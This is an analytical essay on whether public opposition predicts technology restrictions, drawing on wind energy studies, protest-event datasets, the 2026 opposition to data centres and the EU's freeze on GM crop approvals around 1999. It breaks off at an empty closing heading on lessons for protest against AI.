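*Prevalence and Predictors of Wind Energy Opposition in North America* (Stokes et al., 2023) covers wind projects in the United States and Canada between 2000 and 2016. About 17% of the American projects and 18% of the Canadian ones met significant opposition, and the rate rose from roughly one in ten in the early 2000s to nearly one in four by 2016. The median American protest had 23 people. Larger projects drew more opposition, as did projects in American communities with a higher proportion of white residents and in wealthier Canadian communities.

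These figures are a good guide to where opposition arises, but they don't measure which opposition wins. Still, the link with wealth and race suggests that who lives near a project may matter more than how many people march. If 17% of projects meet opposition, researchers properly testing whether broader coalitions win more often would have to start with almost 600 projects to get 100 contested ones. The county study of data centres applies the same kind of design to AI infrastructure.

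### Breadth, duration and composition compared

Duration has the weakest support. Apart from the marginal result in the Belgian experiment, most of the evidence concerns how often people protest, and Wouters and Walgrave's review of earlier work lists some studies that find an effect and others that find little or none. Short campaigns also do not always fail. In Giugni's data, American antinuclear protest peaked after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and then fell quickly, partly because the nuclear industry nearly collapsed and left protesters without a target. The ecology movement protested fairly steadily for two decades, so a forecaster who counted only years of activity would have rated it the greater threat to its opponents.

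Breadth is supported by the most data, but Dahlum's correlation between breadth and success comes from campaigns against autocrats, and the one experiment on national politicians found no significant effect. The experiments on the public, however, show that more varied coalitions get more sympathy, which could matter a good deal when people vote directly on an issue.

For technology rules, a coalition's composition, meaning who takes part, probably has the best support as an explanation for success, though the evidence is limited. Politicians' existing views outweighed every feature of the march in Belgium, the party in control of Congress made a large difference to environmental bills, and Giugni found that protest needed allies. These studies don't cleanly test causation, because a governor's allies may join a campaign when they sense that the governor is ready to act. An experiment that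 showed politicians equally large protests by different groups, such as farmers or students, would be much more convincing. If the farmers had no more effect than the students on a politician who depends on rural votes, composition would lose most of its advantage over breadth as an explanation.

### Should a movement against AI be broad?

People who want stricter AI rules disagree about whether to build a broad movement. Until recently, many people worried about catastrophic risks from AI worked as insiders in laboratories, governments and think tanks. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* complains that almost no major AI safety organisation has tried coalition-building or activism. Supporters of a broad movement want to bring in people whose main concerns are jobs, copyright, privacy or data centres.

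The main argument for broad coalitions is that people with different worries can want the same policy. *We are fighting a shared battle* argues that the actions needed are broadly similar for those who fear extinction and those who fear more ordinary harms. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, accepts anyone who supports its proposed solutions, whatever their reason, its organising director told Transformer for the article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. In the same article, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, thinks the climate movement's many different groups work well together because they share the goal of limiting warming, but is unsure whether AI's critics could agree on a shared goal.

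Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, argues in *Will the AI backlash spill into the streets?* that fast, deep job losses would hit workers of every income and both parties, which could make protests broader and longer than those over privacy or bias. Weinberg adds that if the losses spread slowly from industry to industry, the protests may stay too scattered to become a movement.

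The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a broad movement would do more harm than good, because useful safety policy changes with the technology while mass movements hold on to simple demands. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would have been obsolete within a few years. Road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths fall, but nobody can see whether the risk of an AI catastrophe has fallen. Leicht therefore expects more popular causes, such as general hostility to technology companies, to take the movement over.

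Leicht also worries that politicians will dismiss opposition from the populist right once they learn that safety funders have organised it. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, partly, Leicht thinks, because that opposition looked genuine. Leicht would prefer narrow groups that each speak for one constituency on one issue, such as artists on copyright.

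The Belgian experiment helps to distinguish the effect of varied participants from the effect of varied demands, which this argument often confuses. When some of the marchers in the news report also called for peace in Syria, which hardly any Belgian politician opposed, politicians cared less about the march and agreed with it less. That supports Leicht's point about blurred demands. But varied participants had no detectable negative effect, so a mixed crowd with one clear demand avoids the problem. Leicht's example of a successful movement, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, united people with very different motives behind a single demand. Opposition to data centres in 2026 seems to have had a similar advantage, since a halt is easy to understand and people can want it for unrelated reasons.

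Leicht's question also differs from a forecaster's. Leicht asks whether a movement would reduce the risk of catastrophe, so one that drifted from extinction to electricity bills would be a failure for Leicht. A company planning a data centre would face the same restriction whichever concern motivated it. Leicht also expects vague pressure to make it easier for politicians to pass loosely related measures, which gives a forecaster some reason to expect more restrictions from a broad movement, though it would be harder to predict what kind.

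## What do protest datasets count, and what do they miss?

If who opposes a technology matters more than how many people march, a forecaster needs records of who took part. The usual source is protest-event data, which list demonstrations by date, place, size, participants and demand. The main American datasets are fairly reliable on dates and places but much weaker on crowd size and which groups took part. They also leave out much of what residents do to stop a data centre.

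### How a protest becomes a row of data

On 18 July 2026, about 50 people gathered in California's Imperial County to oppose a data centre that could use 260 million gallons of Colorado River water a year, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). Before this protest can enter a dataset, someone has to find a report of it, confirm that it took place, check that it hasn't already been entered, and code its place, participants and demand. Datasets have different rules for each step, so their totals differ.

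ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) is a non-profit that tracks political violence and demonstrations worldwide. According to ACLED's *United States* (2023), its researchers review more than 2,800 sources on the country. They use social media only from accounts they trust, such as those of journalists, and they don't enter an announced protest until they find a report that it happened. To count as a demonstration, an event needs at least three people and a target such as a government, a policy or a business. Town hall meetings, party rallies and yard signs don't count, nor do strikes in which workers stay at home.

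To remove duplicates, ACLED merges demonstrations of the same type that take place on the same date, near each other and with the same set of participants, unless reports clearly show that they were separate. It also counts each day of a longer protest as a new event. If 20 residents stand outside a county office every day for a week, and on the Saturday five rallies of 500 people each take place around one city, ACLED would probably record seven events for the residents and one for the 2,500 people at the rallies. Merging is sensible because one newspaper may write "five demonstrations" where another writes "demonstrations", but it makes the number of events a poor guide to how many people protested. ACLED also records a protest and a counter-protest in the same place as one event, so a building union that rallies for a project across the street from its opponents adds nothing to the total.

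Crowd size is even harder to record. ACLED has no numerical field for it because it considers crowd estimates among the most biased parts of any report, so it only copies the reported figure into a tag. Organisers of the "No Kings" protests against President Trump in October 2025 estimated that nearly 7 million people took part, while an independent count found 5 to 6.5 million, according to *October 2025 No Kings protests* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Estimates for one of the largest and most closely watched protest days in American history differed by up to 2 million, so a figure for a rural rally that one reporter attended deserves little trust.

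The Crowd Counting Consortium, a project of Harvard Kennedy School and the University of Connecticut, does estimate crowd size. It grew out of Erica Chenoweth and Jeremy Pressman's attempt to count the Women's March of January 2017. According to its *US Protest Events*, researchers have a crowd size for only about 30% of events, which tend to be the larger and better-covered ones. They search news coverage automatically, but they also read organisers' social media accounts, websites and calendars, and accept tips from the public after confirming that the event took place. These additional sources probably make the project better at finding small gatherings that no newspaper covered, but also more dependent on how well organisers publicise themselves.

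### Four datasets compared

GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone) uses software to identify and code events in news reports from around the world. For the Dynamics of Collective Action project, people read decades of *The New York Times* and coded the protests it reported.

| Dataset | Coverage | Period | Participants | Demands | Crowd size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | Worldwide | US data from 2020 | Organisations and identity groups, if reported | In notes, with tags for some topics | Text tag only |
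| Crowd Counting Consortium | United States | 2017 onwards | Organisations, if reported, and political leaning | Claims and issues | About 30% of events |
| GDELT | Worldwide | 1979 onwards | Broad types, such as "civilian" | Very broad types, such as policy change | No |
| Dynamics of Collective Action | United States | 1960–1995 | Yes, in detail | Yes, in detail | If reported |

The newspaper project has the richest record of participants, which makes it useful for studying nuclear power protests, but it ends long before AI became an issue. GDELT is very fast and covers nearly every country, but its protest categories are too broad to distinguish a march against a data centre from one against a tax. ACLED and the Crowd Counting Consortium are therefore the realistic choices for studying AI protests.

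The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Protest Tracker* includes only significant antigovernment protests and listed 107 worldwide in the twelve months to September 2026. According to Business Standard's *India leads world in demonstrations for fifth straight year* (2026), ACLED recorded 18,074 demonstrations in India in the first nine months of 2026, or 17.5% of the world total, which implies about 103,000 worldwide. The two totals measure different things because Carnegie counts a whole wave of marches as one protest. Carnegie also lists what triggered each protest, which would help researchers studying triggers, but a local fight over a data centre would rarely be big enough to be included.

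### Checking the data against other records

Police records offer one way to find out how much newspapers miss. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Daniel Myers found that local newspapers in Madison, Wisconsin, covered 32% of the 382 public events in police records for 1994. The newspapers were more likely to cover events that were large, involved some conflict or took place in central locations. John McCarthy and colleagues made a similar comparison for Washington, DC, and found that the media ignored most demonstrations and that size was one of the best predictors of coverage. Both studies predate social media, where organisers' own posts now fill part of the gap. But many local newspapers have closed since those studies, and many disputes over data centres take place in rural counties.

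Software makes the opposite mistake of recording protests that never happened. Wei Wang and colleagues checked a sample of the news articles behind GDELT's protest records and reported in *Science* in 2016 that only about a fifth described a real protest. A sudden rise in GDELT's count may therefore mean only that journalists are writing more about protest.

Indian police counted 115,837 "agitations" in 2016, the last year they published figures, according to Deshmukh (2026), in *インド、世界のデモ発生件数に占める割合で5年連続首位*, a Japanese summary of the Business Standard article. ACLED's 2026 total for India is on course to reach about 24,000, roughly a fifth as many. The counts are ten years apart and, as Deshmukh warns, their definitions may not be comparable, so the gap doesn't show that ACLED misses four protests in five.

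Old data also change. When ACLED adopts a productive new source, its researchers first add that source's past events, which prevents an artificial jump in event counts but changes the earlier record. A researcher who tests in 2027 whether protest predicted a decision in July 2026 might therefore use events that ACLED had not yet recorded at the time. The Crowd Counting Consortium gives each version of its data a separate identifier, so researchers can go back to the version a forecaster would have had.

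### Data centre demonstrations in 2026

ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026), published in May, counted close to 75 demonstrations against data centres in the United States since January. Over 40% took place in April, or about 30, roughly double the earlier average of about 15 a month.

About 4% of the 789 American demonstrations in April were about data centres. Total demonstrations had fallen by 76% from March, when the third round of No Kings protests took place, so the data centre share in March was probably around half a percent. The share therefore rose about eightfold while the number of data centre demonstrations doubled, which is a good reason to use the number, not the share, as a warning sign.

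ACLED later predicted that these demonstrations, which it attributed to grassroots concerns, would probably increase before the November midterm elections, a fairly safe forecast given the trend. Just before the vote, it also examined how data centre opposition, immigration protests and the No Kings movement could shape key congressional races. Data centre opposition may have had more effect on local votes, since few voters chose a candidate because of AI but nearly all local ballot measures against data centres passed. ACLED also found that protests against Flock, a company whose cameras read licence plates, rose in August to more than double the previous record. Whether these count as protests against AI depends on the definition.

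Lists of anti-AI demonstrations compiled by volunteers can also mix protests about AI with protests about other issues. In the summer of 2025, about 60 people protested in London because they believed Google DeepMind had broken its safety commitments when it released a model. Voice actors in Mexico City demanded rules on voice cloning, and activists targeted the data company Palantir over its work for the Israeli military and American immigration authorities. All three could appear on a list of protests against AI companies, but only the first two were mainly about AI. These lists are useful for finding events and new groups, but they are a poor basis for measuring trends because the number of entries depends on how much time the volunteers have.

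### The protests of 18 July 2026

The group HumansFirst coordinated the first nationwide day of protest against data centres. Reuters reported 142 protests in 42 states, while some other reports gave 125 places. Both figures come from organisers, whose lists of registered sites can easily include some where nobody turned up. Neither is therefore comparable to a count by ACLED, whose researchers look for evidence of each event.

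There is no reliable attendance figure. HumansFirst's spokesman had no national or city counts. CoStar News' *Data center opponents say protests signal growing political significance* (2026) reported "thousands" of protesters without giving a source. Reuters found about a dozen people each in Atlanta and Tyler, Texas, and 50 in Imperial County. An average of 12 people at each of the 142 sites would make a national total of about 1,700, and an average of 50 would make 7,100. "Thousands" is plausible, though nobody knows whether a few sites had far larger crowds. Even 7,100 would be under 2% of the lowest estimate for the Tea Party rallies of April 2009, to which Kremer compared the campaign.

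Local organisers told Reuters that turnout on 18 July was lower than they expected in some places. If Susanne Lohmann's theory of protest as information is right, politicians may have learned that opposition was less intense than they had feared. But New York had already halted permits four days earlier. Turnout was also a poor measure of how people would vote, since voters rejected data centres in nearly every local contest in November.

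A row in a dataset would also omit where protesters came from and what organisers wanted. The people at the Atlanta protest had travelled from smaller Georgia towns where developers are building the largest data centres, but a dataset would record them in Atlanta. Kremer and some other organisers said they did not support moratoriums like New York's. Their demands included transparency, protection of resources and well-paid union jobs. A forecaster who counted all 142 protests as support for a moratorium would have misread at least some of them.

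### Trackers of groups and projects

Several organisations now track opposition to data centres specifically. Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, which researches AI and tests AI systems for weaknesses, according to Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026*. It publishes its main findings free and sells the rest. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) comes as a ten-slide summary and a longer report with details of each project. The news company Heatmap sells Heatmap Pro to developers of clean energy and data centres. Subscribers get maps of local opposition and restrictions, forecasts of how a county will react, and advice on the messages most likely to win approval.

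*Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026), citing Data Center Watch, reports that active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 at the end of March 2026, across 49 states. Some of that increase may come from better searching, since groups are easier to find once they are in the news. At about the same time, a report by three campaign organisations identified far fewer groups, 268 local ones that organise through Facebook, in 37 states, according to OK Energy Today's *Growing technology battles* (2026). It also said that more than 360,000 Americans had mobilised. If that figure is the groups' combined membership, the average group has over 1,300 members. Joining a Facebook group takes one click, and some people join several, so the number who did anything more may be far smaller.

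Neither total shows how varied the groups are. Rogelberg describes a coalition of 500 groups that is a better sign of breadth. Its backers include the environmental organisations Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth and the civil rights organisation NAACP. Data Center Watch's lead researcher, Miquel Vila, told Rogelberg that Democrats tend to object on environmental grounds, while Republicans complain about secrecy, property values and utility rates.

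Heatmap has counted 129 contested data centres in Republican-voting areas. This is useful evidence that the issue crosses party lines, but the count is based on how the surrounding area voted, and a project's opponents in a Republican county may be mostly Democrats.

### Blocked, delayed or cancelled

Data Center Watch reports that local opposition "blocked or delayed" at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. For the same quarter, Liberty Nation cites Heatmap figures of nearly 100 projects with local resistance and around 20 cancelled. Both sets of figures can be correct, because a project delayed three months by an extra hearing counts toward Data Center Watch's total but not toward Heatmap's cancellations. However, subtracting 20 from 75 doesn't give a reliable count of projects that were only delayed, because the two organisations keep separate lists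 and may use different criteria.

The gap matters when somebody turns the counts into a rate. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that Heatmap's review of 2025 put the number of planned data centres at 770, while CoStar News reported more than 1,500 in July 2026. With 20 cancellations and 1,500 projects, opposition stopped 1.3% of planned data centres in one quarter. With 75 disruptions and 770 projects, it affected 9.7%, more than seven times the share. A developer's decision about insurance could easily depend on which pair of numbers somebody chose.

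It is also difficult to determine why a project stopped. In Wake County, North Carolina, the developer Natelli Investments withdrew its applications for a 250-megawatt data centre, citing changes to zoning rules. Residents had also protested, signed petitions and gone to public meetings, as Rogelberg describes. People compiling a tracker have to decide whether opposition stopped the project, which depends partly on why the zoning rules changed. Cancellation is a better outcome to forecast than delay because it is easier to verify and harder to undo. Delays can happen for many reasons, and a project reported as delayed in March may be under construction by June.

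According to Gizmodo, Heatmap's review also found that about 40% of projects that face sustained opposition are eventually cancelled. The chance of cancellation for a newly contested project is probably lower, because some campaigns fade and a forecaster can't be sure at the start which ones will last.

### Opposition that never marches

There were 833 active opposition groups by the end of March but only about 75 demonstrations from January through April, or roughly one for every eleven groups. Some small protests surely went unrecorded, but most of these groups were probably doing something other than demonstrating.

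Much of that activity falls outside the definition of a demonstration. Residents who fill a council chamber to oppose a rezoning are at a public meeting, which ACLED excludes as ordinary political activity. Petitions involve no gathering, though Data Center Watch counted nearly as many signatures in the first quarter as in the whole second half of 2025. After the council in Festus, Missouri, approved a data centre, voters removed all four council members who were up for election, according to the May overview. Protest counts would not include that vote either.

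Lawsuits are even less visible in protest datasets. In New Mexico, the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, challenged the state's approval of wells that would supply a large data centre called Project Jupiter. PBS quotes a water lawyer from a pecan-farming family, who is running for county office as a Republican, on how farmers and ranchers worry about their water rights. A forecaster would want to know that an environmental group and Republican farmers share a grievance, but a dataset of marches would probably contain neither. Vila expects more of these fights to move to the courts, in which case the number of protests could fall while the opposition becomes more effective.

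The Crowd Counting Consortium covers only the United States, so it would miss protests in Europe. On 6 and 7 November 2026, residents, environmental organisations, trade unions and politicians there took part in a coordinated campaign against data centres, according to Xinhua's *Europe faces growing backlash against data centers amid resource concerns* (2026). Dutch police arrested more than 200 people at a Microsoft construction site in Amsterdam, and hundreds joined Ireland's first national protest on the issue in Dublin. Even ACLED's worldwide data would miss the signatures that campaigners in Warsaw collected for a pause in permits.

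### Measuring breadth

The simplest measure of breadth is the number of kinds of groups in an opposition, but that gives a single priest at a march of a thousand farmers the same weight as the farmers. The effective number of groups corrects for this. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the opposition that belong to each kind of group, then

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …).

With shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the squares add up to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so N is 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Three equal groups would give an N of 3. If one kind of group supplies 90% of a coalition and ten others supply 1% each, the coalition has eleven kinds of member but an N of only 1.2. Political scientists use the same formula to count the effective number of parties in a parliament.

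The result depends heavily on the categories. If the group with half the opposition is "farmers", splitting it into equal numbers of grain and cattle farmers raises N from 2.6 to 3.9, although nobody new has joined. A forecaster should therefore fix the list of categories before looking at any case and use the same list for every case.

N also depends on whether the shares are of events or of people. Suppose residents hold five rallies of 50 people, unions hold three of 1,000 and churches hold two of 100. The shares of events are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so N is 2.6. If we count people instead, unions supply 87% of the total and N is 1.3. Most events have no size estimate, so shares of events are usually the only option.

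Missing events can push the index in either direction. If farmers hold 100 small protests and students hold 20 large ones, a dataset that records 30% of the small protests and 90% of the large ones will contain 30 by farmers and 18 by students. That gives an N of 1.9, when the true N is 1.4. The coalition looks broader than it is because the dataset misses most protests by its largest group.

It is easier to measure where protests happen than which groups take part. *Will historic protests against ICE shape the midterms?* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that pro-immigrant protests in March 2026 took place in over 30% of American counties, which contain 80% of the population. For the protests of 18 July, Reuters reported 18 events in Texas, 11 in Georgia, 8 in California and 7 each in Pennsylvania, Florida and Indiana. If no other state had more than seven, the effective number of states was between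 19 and 23, depending on how the other 84 events were spread over the other 36 states. That is a wide spread for a first attempt, although one organisation coordinated the protests.

The best existing sources on the kinds of groups involved are ACLED's field for associated organisations and identities and the Crowd Counting Consortium's lists of organisations, though both depend on what reporters or organisers chose to mention. Political leaning is available more consistently, but it has only three categories (left, right and other), so N can never exceed 3. Researchers also often calculate shares within one side. For instance, *New Data Shows Number of Pro-Immigration Rallies Has Escalated* (Phillips, 2026) reports that immigration accounted for about 22% of left-leaning protests over a decade. The same calculation for data centres would leave out any protest that coders had classed as right-leaning,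 and so would miss much of what makes this opposition unusual.

Public hearings may be a better source than any of these. Many councils publish minutes or recordings in which speakers give their names and often say whether they farm, belong to a union or live next door. Researchers would have to code these records by hand, county by county, but the data would cover the people the decision-makers heard, and every entry would have a date before the vote.

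## How did opposition to genetically modified food lead to a European freeze?

Protest counts would have given little warning of Europe's freeze on genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory. Campaigners in the late 1990s blocked ships, tore up trial fields and lobbied supermarkets, but their demonstrations were small. Yet in June 1999, twelve of the European Union's fifteen governments declared they would suspend new approvals or apply a much stricter standard. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004.

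### From approvals to a freeze

A 1990 directive required companies to get EU approval before they sold a GM crop. By October 1998 the EU had approved 18, including maize, rapeseed, chicory and soya, according to the Czech environmental news site Enviweb. Many governments also promoted biotechnology as an industry, so the freeze reversed their own policy.

In March 1996, after years of insisting that British beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease). Later that year, American soya beans genetically modified to survive the weedkiller Roundup reached Europe mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained them. *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (Bernauer, 2003) reports that most analysts date the turning point in the controversy over genetically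 modified food to 1996–97.

In January 1997 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved an insect-resistant maize, although hardly any government besides France's supported it. Austria and Luxembourg banned the maize within about two months. In February, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) describes how coverage of Dolly shifted within three days from scientific triumph to eugenics and designer babies. Dolly was unrelated to modified soya, but both stories were about scientists altering living things.

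In Britain, the small supermarket chain Iceland announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. That August the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on television that rats fed on experimental GM potatoes had grown poorly and had weaker immune systems. His institute suspended him, and the story returned to the front pages in February 1999 when a group of scientists defended him. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, later judged the study flawed, but by then the large supermarket chains were already dropping GM ingredients.

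When EU environment ministers met on 24 and 25 June 1999, two groups of countries made declarations about authorising genetically modified (GM) products (eu.dk's *1999 Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999)). Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg said they would take steps to have new authorisations suspended until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden said they would not authorise any GM product until someone had demonstrated that it did no harm. Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither declaration.

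Approvals had already stopped before the sudden announcement. Enviweb dates the last GM food approval to April 1998 and the last approval of a living plant, two kinds of carnation, to October 1998. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) reported that the ministers rejected French and Greek calls for a formal moratorium. According to India Environment Portal's *Moratorium on GMOS*, the German minister Jürgen Trittin said that it would be a moratorium in practice, though they could not legally call it one. The question "Will the EU adopt a moratorium?" would therefore have resolved no, while "Will the EU stop approving GM crops?" would have resolved yes.

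### Public opinion before and after

The Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, covered GM food in late 1996 and late 1999. Gaskell classes people as opponents if they thought GM food useless, risky, morally unacceptable and not worth encouraging. Between the two surveys, opponents rose from 39% to 53% of the "decided public", Gaskell's term for people who gave one of the three most common sets of answers.

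That rise exaggerates how many people turned against GM food. Among everyone interviewed, opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. If opponents had stayed at 20%, the loss of supporters alone would have raised the headline figure from 39% to 49%. Most of the change therefore came from people who stopped supporting GM food without becoming firm opponents.

Support for GM food differed widely between countries. The table gives the share of people with an opinion who agreed that GM food should be encouraged, as a simple average across the countries in each group.

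| Position in June 1999 | Support in 1996 | Support in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Would suspend approvals (5 countries) | 44% | 31% |
| Would approve nothing without proof of no harm (7) | 50% | 44% |
| Signed neither declaration (3) | 57% | 43% |

The 1996 figures loosely match what governments did three years later. The five least supportive countries were Austria, Denmark, Sweden, France and Luxembourg, and three of those were among the five that promised to suspend approvals. Picking five countries at random would have got one or two right. Finland and Spain, where about two-thirds supported GM food, still signed the second declaration.

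The 1999 figures can't serve as a warning sign because the interviews took place in November and December, five months after the declarations. Government and supermarket decisions may have caused some of the fall in support. In Gaskell's British focus groups, people took the supermarkets' withdrawal of GM food as confirmation that it had been unsafe all along.

### Who joined the opposition, and when

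| Group | Active from | Time before June 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental groups and Green parties | 1980s | Over ten years |
| Consumer organisations | 1996 | About two and a half years |
| Small farmers, especially in France | Early 1998 | About a year and a half |
| Supermarkets | March 1998 (Iceland), spring 1999 (large chains) | 15 months, then a few months at most |

In early 1997, the opposition consisted mainly of environmental and consumer groups. It was much broader by the end, when it also included some religious groups and scientists. The supermarkets, which did the most to change what people could buy, joined last.

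The campaign's length depends on when it is counted from. Environmental groups had questioned GM crops since the 1980s with little effect, because few people knew what the technology was. If it is counted from the arrival of the soya in late 1996, the campaign had lasted just under two years when approvals stopped and about two and a half when ministers made their declarations. A forecaster who took a campaign's length as a sign of its strength would have been wrong for most of the 1980s and 1990s.

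Elections, as well as campaigning, changed who decided on GM crops. Green politicians ran the environment ministries in Italy from 1996, France from June 1997 and Germany from October 1998. These ministers sat in the Council, where governments voted on GM crops, which gave small parties unusual influence over the issue.

### The view from early 1997

In March 1997, a forecaster would have had mixed evidence on whether the EU would go a full year without approving a GM crop before the end of 2000. Austria and Luxembourg had just banned a GM maize, BSE had damaged trust in food regulators, and most governments had declined to support the maize's approval. But the Commission had approved it anyway, 61% of people with an opinion supported GM food in some form, and the EU had never stopped approvals before.

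A probability of around 10% would have been defensible, despite its very poor Brier score of 0.81, because much of what mattered had not happened yet. President Chirac had not called the early election that brought the French Greens into government, and no supermarket had withdrawn GM ingredients. France was still the maize's main supporter. Even in June 1999, the Commission was processing applications that had come through France, Ireland and Italy, according to the EU research news service CORDIS.

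By January 1999, a forecaster could reasonably have put the chance of a freeze above 50%. Several countries had national bans, Greens held three environment ministries, and the EU had approved nothing for three months. The lack of approvals was the best warning sign by then, and anyone could check it in official records. The 1996 survey would also have helped predict which countries would act, but it gave little idea of when.

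### The same crops in the United States

American farmers grew the same soya and maize. *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) reports that the British movement effectively closed its market to GM food, while a similar American movement had a negligible impact. Bernauer reports that US agencies approved most requests through fairly informal notifications, and that more than 50 GM crop varieties had reached the American market by the early 2000s. By 2017, 94% of American soya was genetically modified.

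The United States had trigger events too. Dolly was news there, and in September 2000 campaigners found traces of StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Food companies recalled hundreds of products and the manufacturer withdrew the maize, but regulators kept approving other GM crops.

The American opposition had some success. Gaskell notes that some manufacturers switched to non-GM ingredients for baby food. Bernauer finds that Europe's restrictions helped to delay GM wheat and rice. American farmers who export grain have good reason to avoid a crop that foreign buyers will reject, so a regulatory shock in one market can change decisions in another where regulators have not acted.

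### Four explanations for the difference

**Coalition make-up.** The breadth of the coalitions alone does not explain the difference well, since Schurman and Munro describe the two movements as similar. European campaigners also had allies in government, as Edwin Amenta's theory of political mediation would suggest. But some of the seven governments that signed the second declaration had no Green environment minister, so allies cannot be the whole explanation.

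Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, argues that the structure of the food industry was a primary reason the movement succeeded in Western Europe. The chief executive of the supermarket chain Iceland was a member of Greenpeace, according to Gaskell, and the other British chains followed mostly to protect their competitive position. Soya was a minor ingredient in many processed foods, so removing it was probably cheaper than losing customers to a rival that advertised itself as GM-free. The chains behaved rather like the rioters in Granovetter's model, where one is willing to go first and others join as the number grows.

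Retailers' decisions explain why GM food left the shelves better than they explain the freeze on approvals. Britain's supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, but its government signed neither declaration, and The Independent reported that the government considered existing safeguards satisfactory. Austria and Luxembourg had banned the maize a year before the supermarket chain Iceland acted. A forecast that covered only government decisions would have missed the event that closed the British market to companies selling GM ingredients.

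**Trust after mad cow disease.** Gaskell found that Europeans were neutral about GM crops but opposed GM food, and suggests that BSE had made them more careful about what they ate. This is plausible, but the differences between countries don't fit it well. Britain had by far the most BSE cases and did not join the freeze. Austria, which had no recorded case until 2001, was among the first to ban the maize and had the lowest support for GM food in 1996. Supporters also still outnumbered opponents in the 1996 survey, which took place more than six months after the British admission about BSE. BSE may have made people more receptive to later alarms, but it does not explain which governments acted.

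EU ministers voted by qualified majority, and larger countries had more votes. In 1999 a proposal needed 62 of the 87 votes, so 26 could block it. The five governments that wanted to suspend approvals had 30 (ten each for France and Italy, five for Greece, three for Denmark and two for Luxembourg). Without Greece they would have had 25, one too few to block a proposal. A Commission spokesman told The Independent that "there isn't and won't be a sufficient majority for new products".

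The freeze was avoidable under the rules, because the Commission could approve a crop itself when ministers failed to agree, as it had done for the maize in 1997. In 1999, according to BioWorld, it insisted that it was legally obliged to keep processing applications, of which more than a dozen were pending, but it approved none. Its members had resigned in March over a mismanagement scandal and were only caretakers, which may have made them less willing to overrule governments. The voting rules explain why five countries were enough, but not the timing, because similar rules applied when the Commission approved the maize.

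Bernauer attributes the gap between Europe and America to a combination of public opinion, interest groups and institutions. Two cases that differ in so many ways are not enough to determine how much each factor contributed. The most convincing explanation of the freeze is that ministers sympathetic to the opponents took office in a system where a minority could withhold approval. In the United States, agencies made these decisions without a vote of ministers, so opponents had no equivalent way to block them.

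### How long the reversal lasted

Officials underestimated how long the freeze would last. The Environment Commissioner, Margot Wallström, indicated that it would end in 2000, according to a news report reposted by the campaign site GMWatch (2000). BioCentury forecast that it would last until about 2002. Approvals resumed in May 2004, when the Commission approved a type of sweetcorn after ministers again failed to agree.

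National bans continued after that. In June 2005, 22 of the 25 member states rejected proposals to lift bans in five countries, according to LabOnline's *EU ministers uphold sovereign right to ban GMOs*. Times Higher Education's *Council's refusal to lift national restrictions casts doubt over GMO rules* (2005) reported that this was the first time ministers had reached a qualified majority against the Commission on GM products.

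After the United States, Canada and Argentina complained, a World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the freeze had unduly delayed approvals and that the national bans lacked proper risk assessments. It did not rule on whether GM food was safe. The ruling had little practical effect, because approvals had already resumed and several governments kept their bans.

A proposal to let countries opt out of growing approved GM crops stalled in 2012 because France, Britain, Germany and Belgium would not support it, according to the *GMO Campaign Blog* (2012) of the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament. The EU adopted an opt-out law in 2015, and 17 countries and parts of two others used it that year. Among people with a view, support for GM food fell in France from 43% in 1996 to 16% in 2010, and in Greece from 49% to 10%.

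Cost also kept new crops out. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti estimate in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that getting a GM plant through the EU's rules often costs several tens of millions of euros, which only large multinationals can afford. The rules remained after the alarm that produced them had faded, as one would expect from Peters and Hogwood's work on agencies.

In June 2026 the EU relaxed its rules for some plants made with newer gene-editing methods. According to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional, while those with more complex changes will stay under the GM rules. The lighter treatment excludes plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides, the two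 traits that set off the controversy in 1996. The European Commission says the law will apply from 17 July 2028, which is 29 years after the declarations.

The coalition has also changed. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reported that Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farm organisations and cooperatives, called the new law a "landmark decision". The main farm lobby was never as hostile to GM crops as the small farmers who destroyed them in France, so a forecaster who recorded both groups as "farmers" would have missed the difference.

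### Lessons for protest against AI

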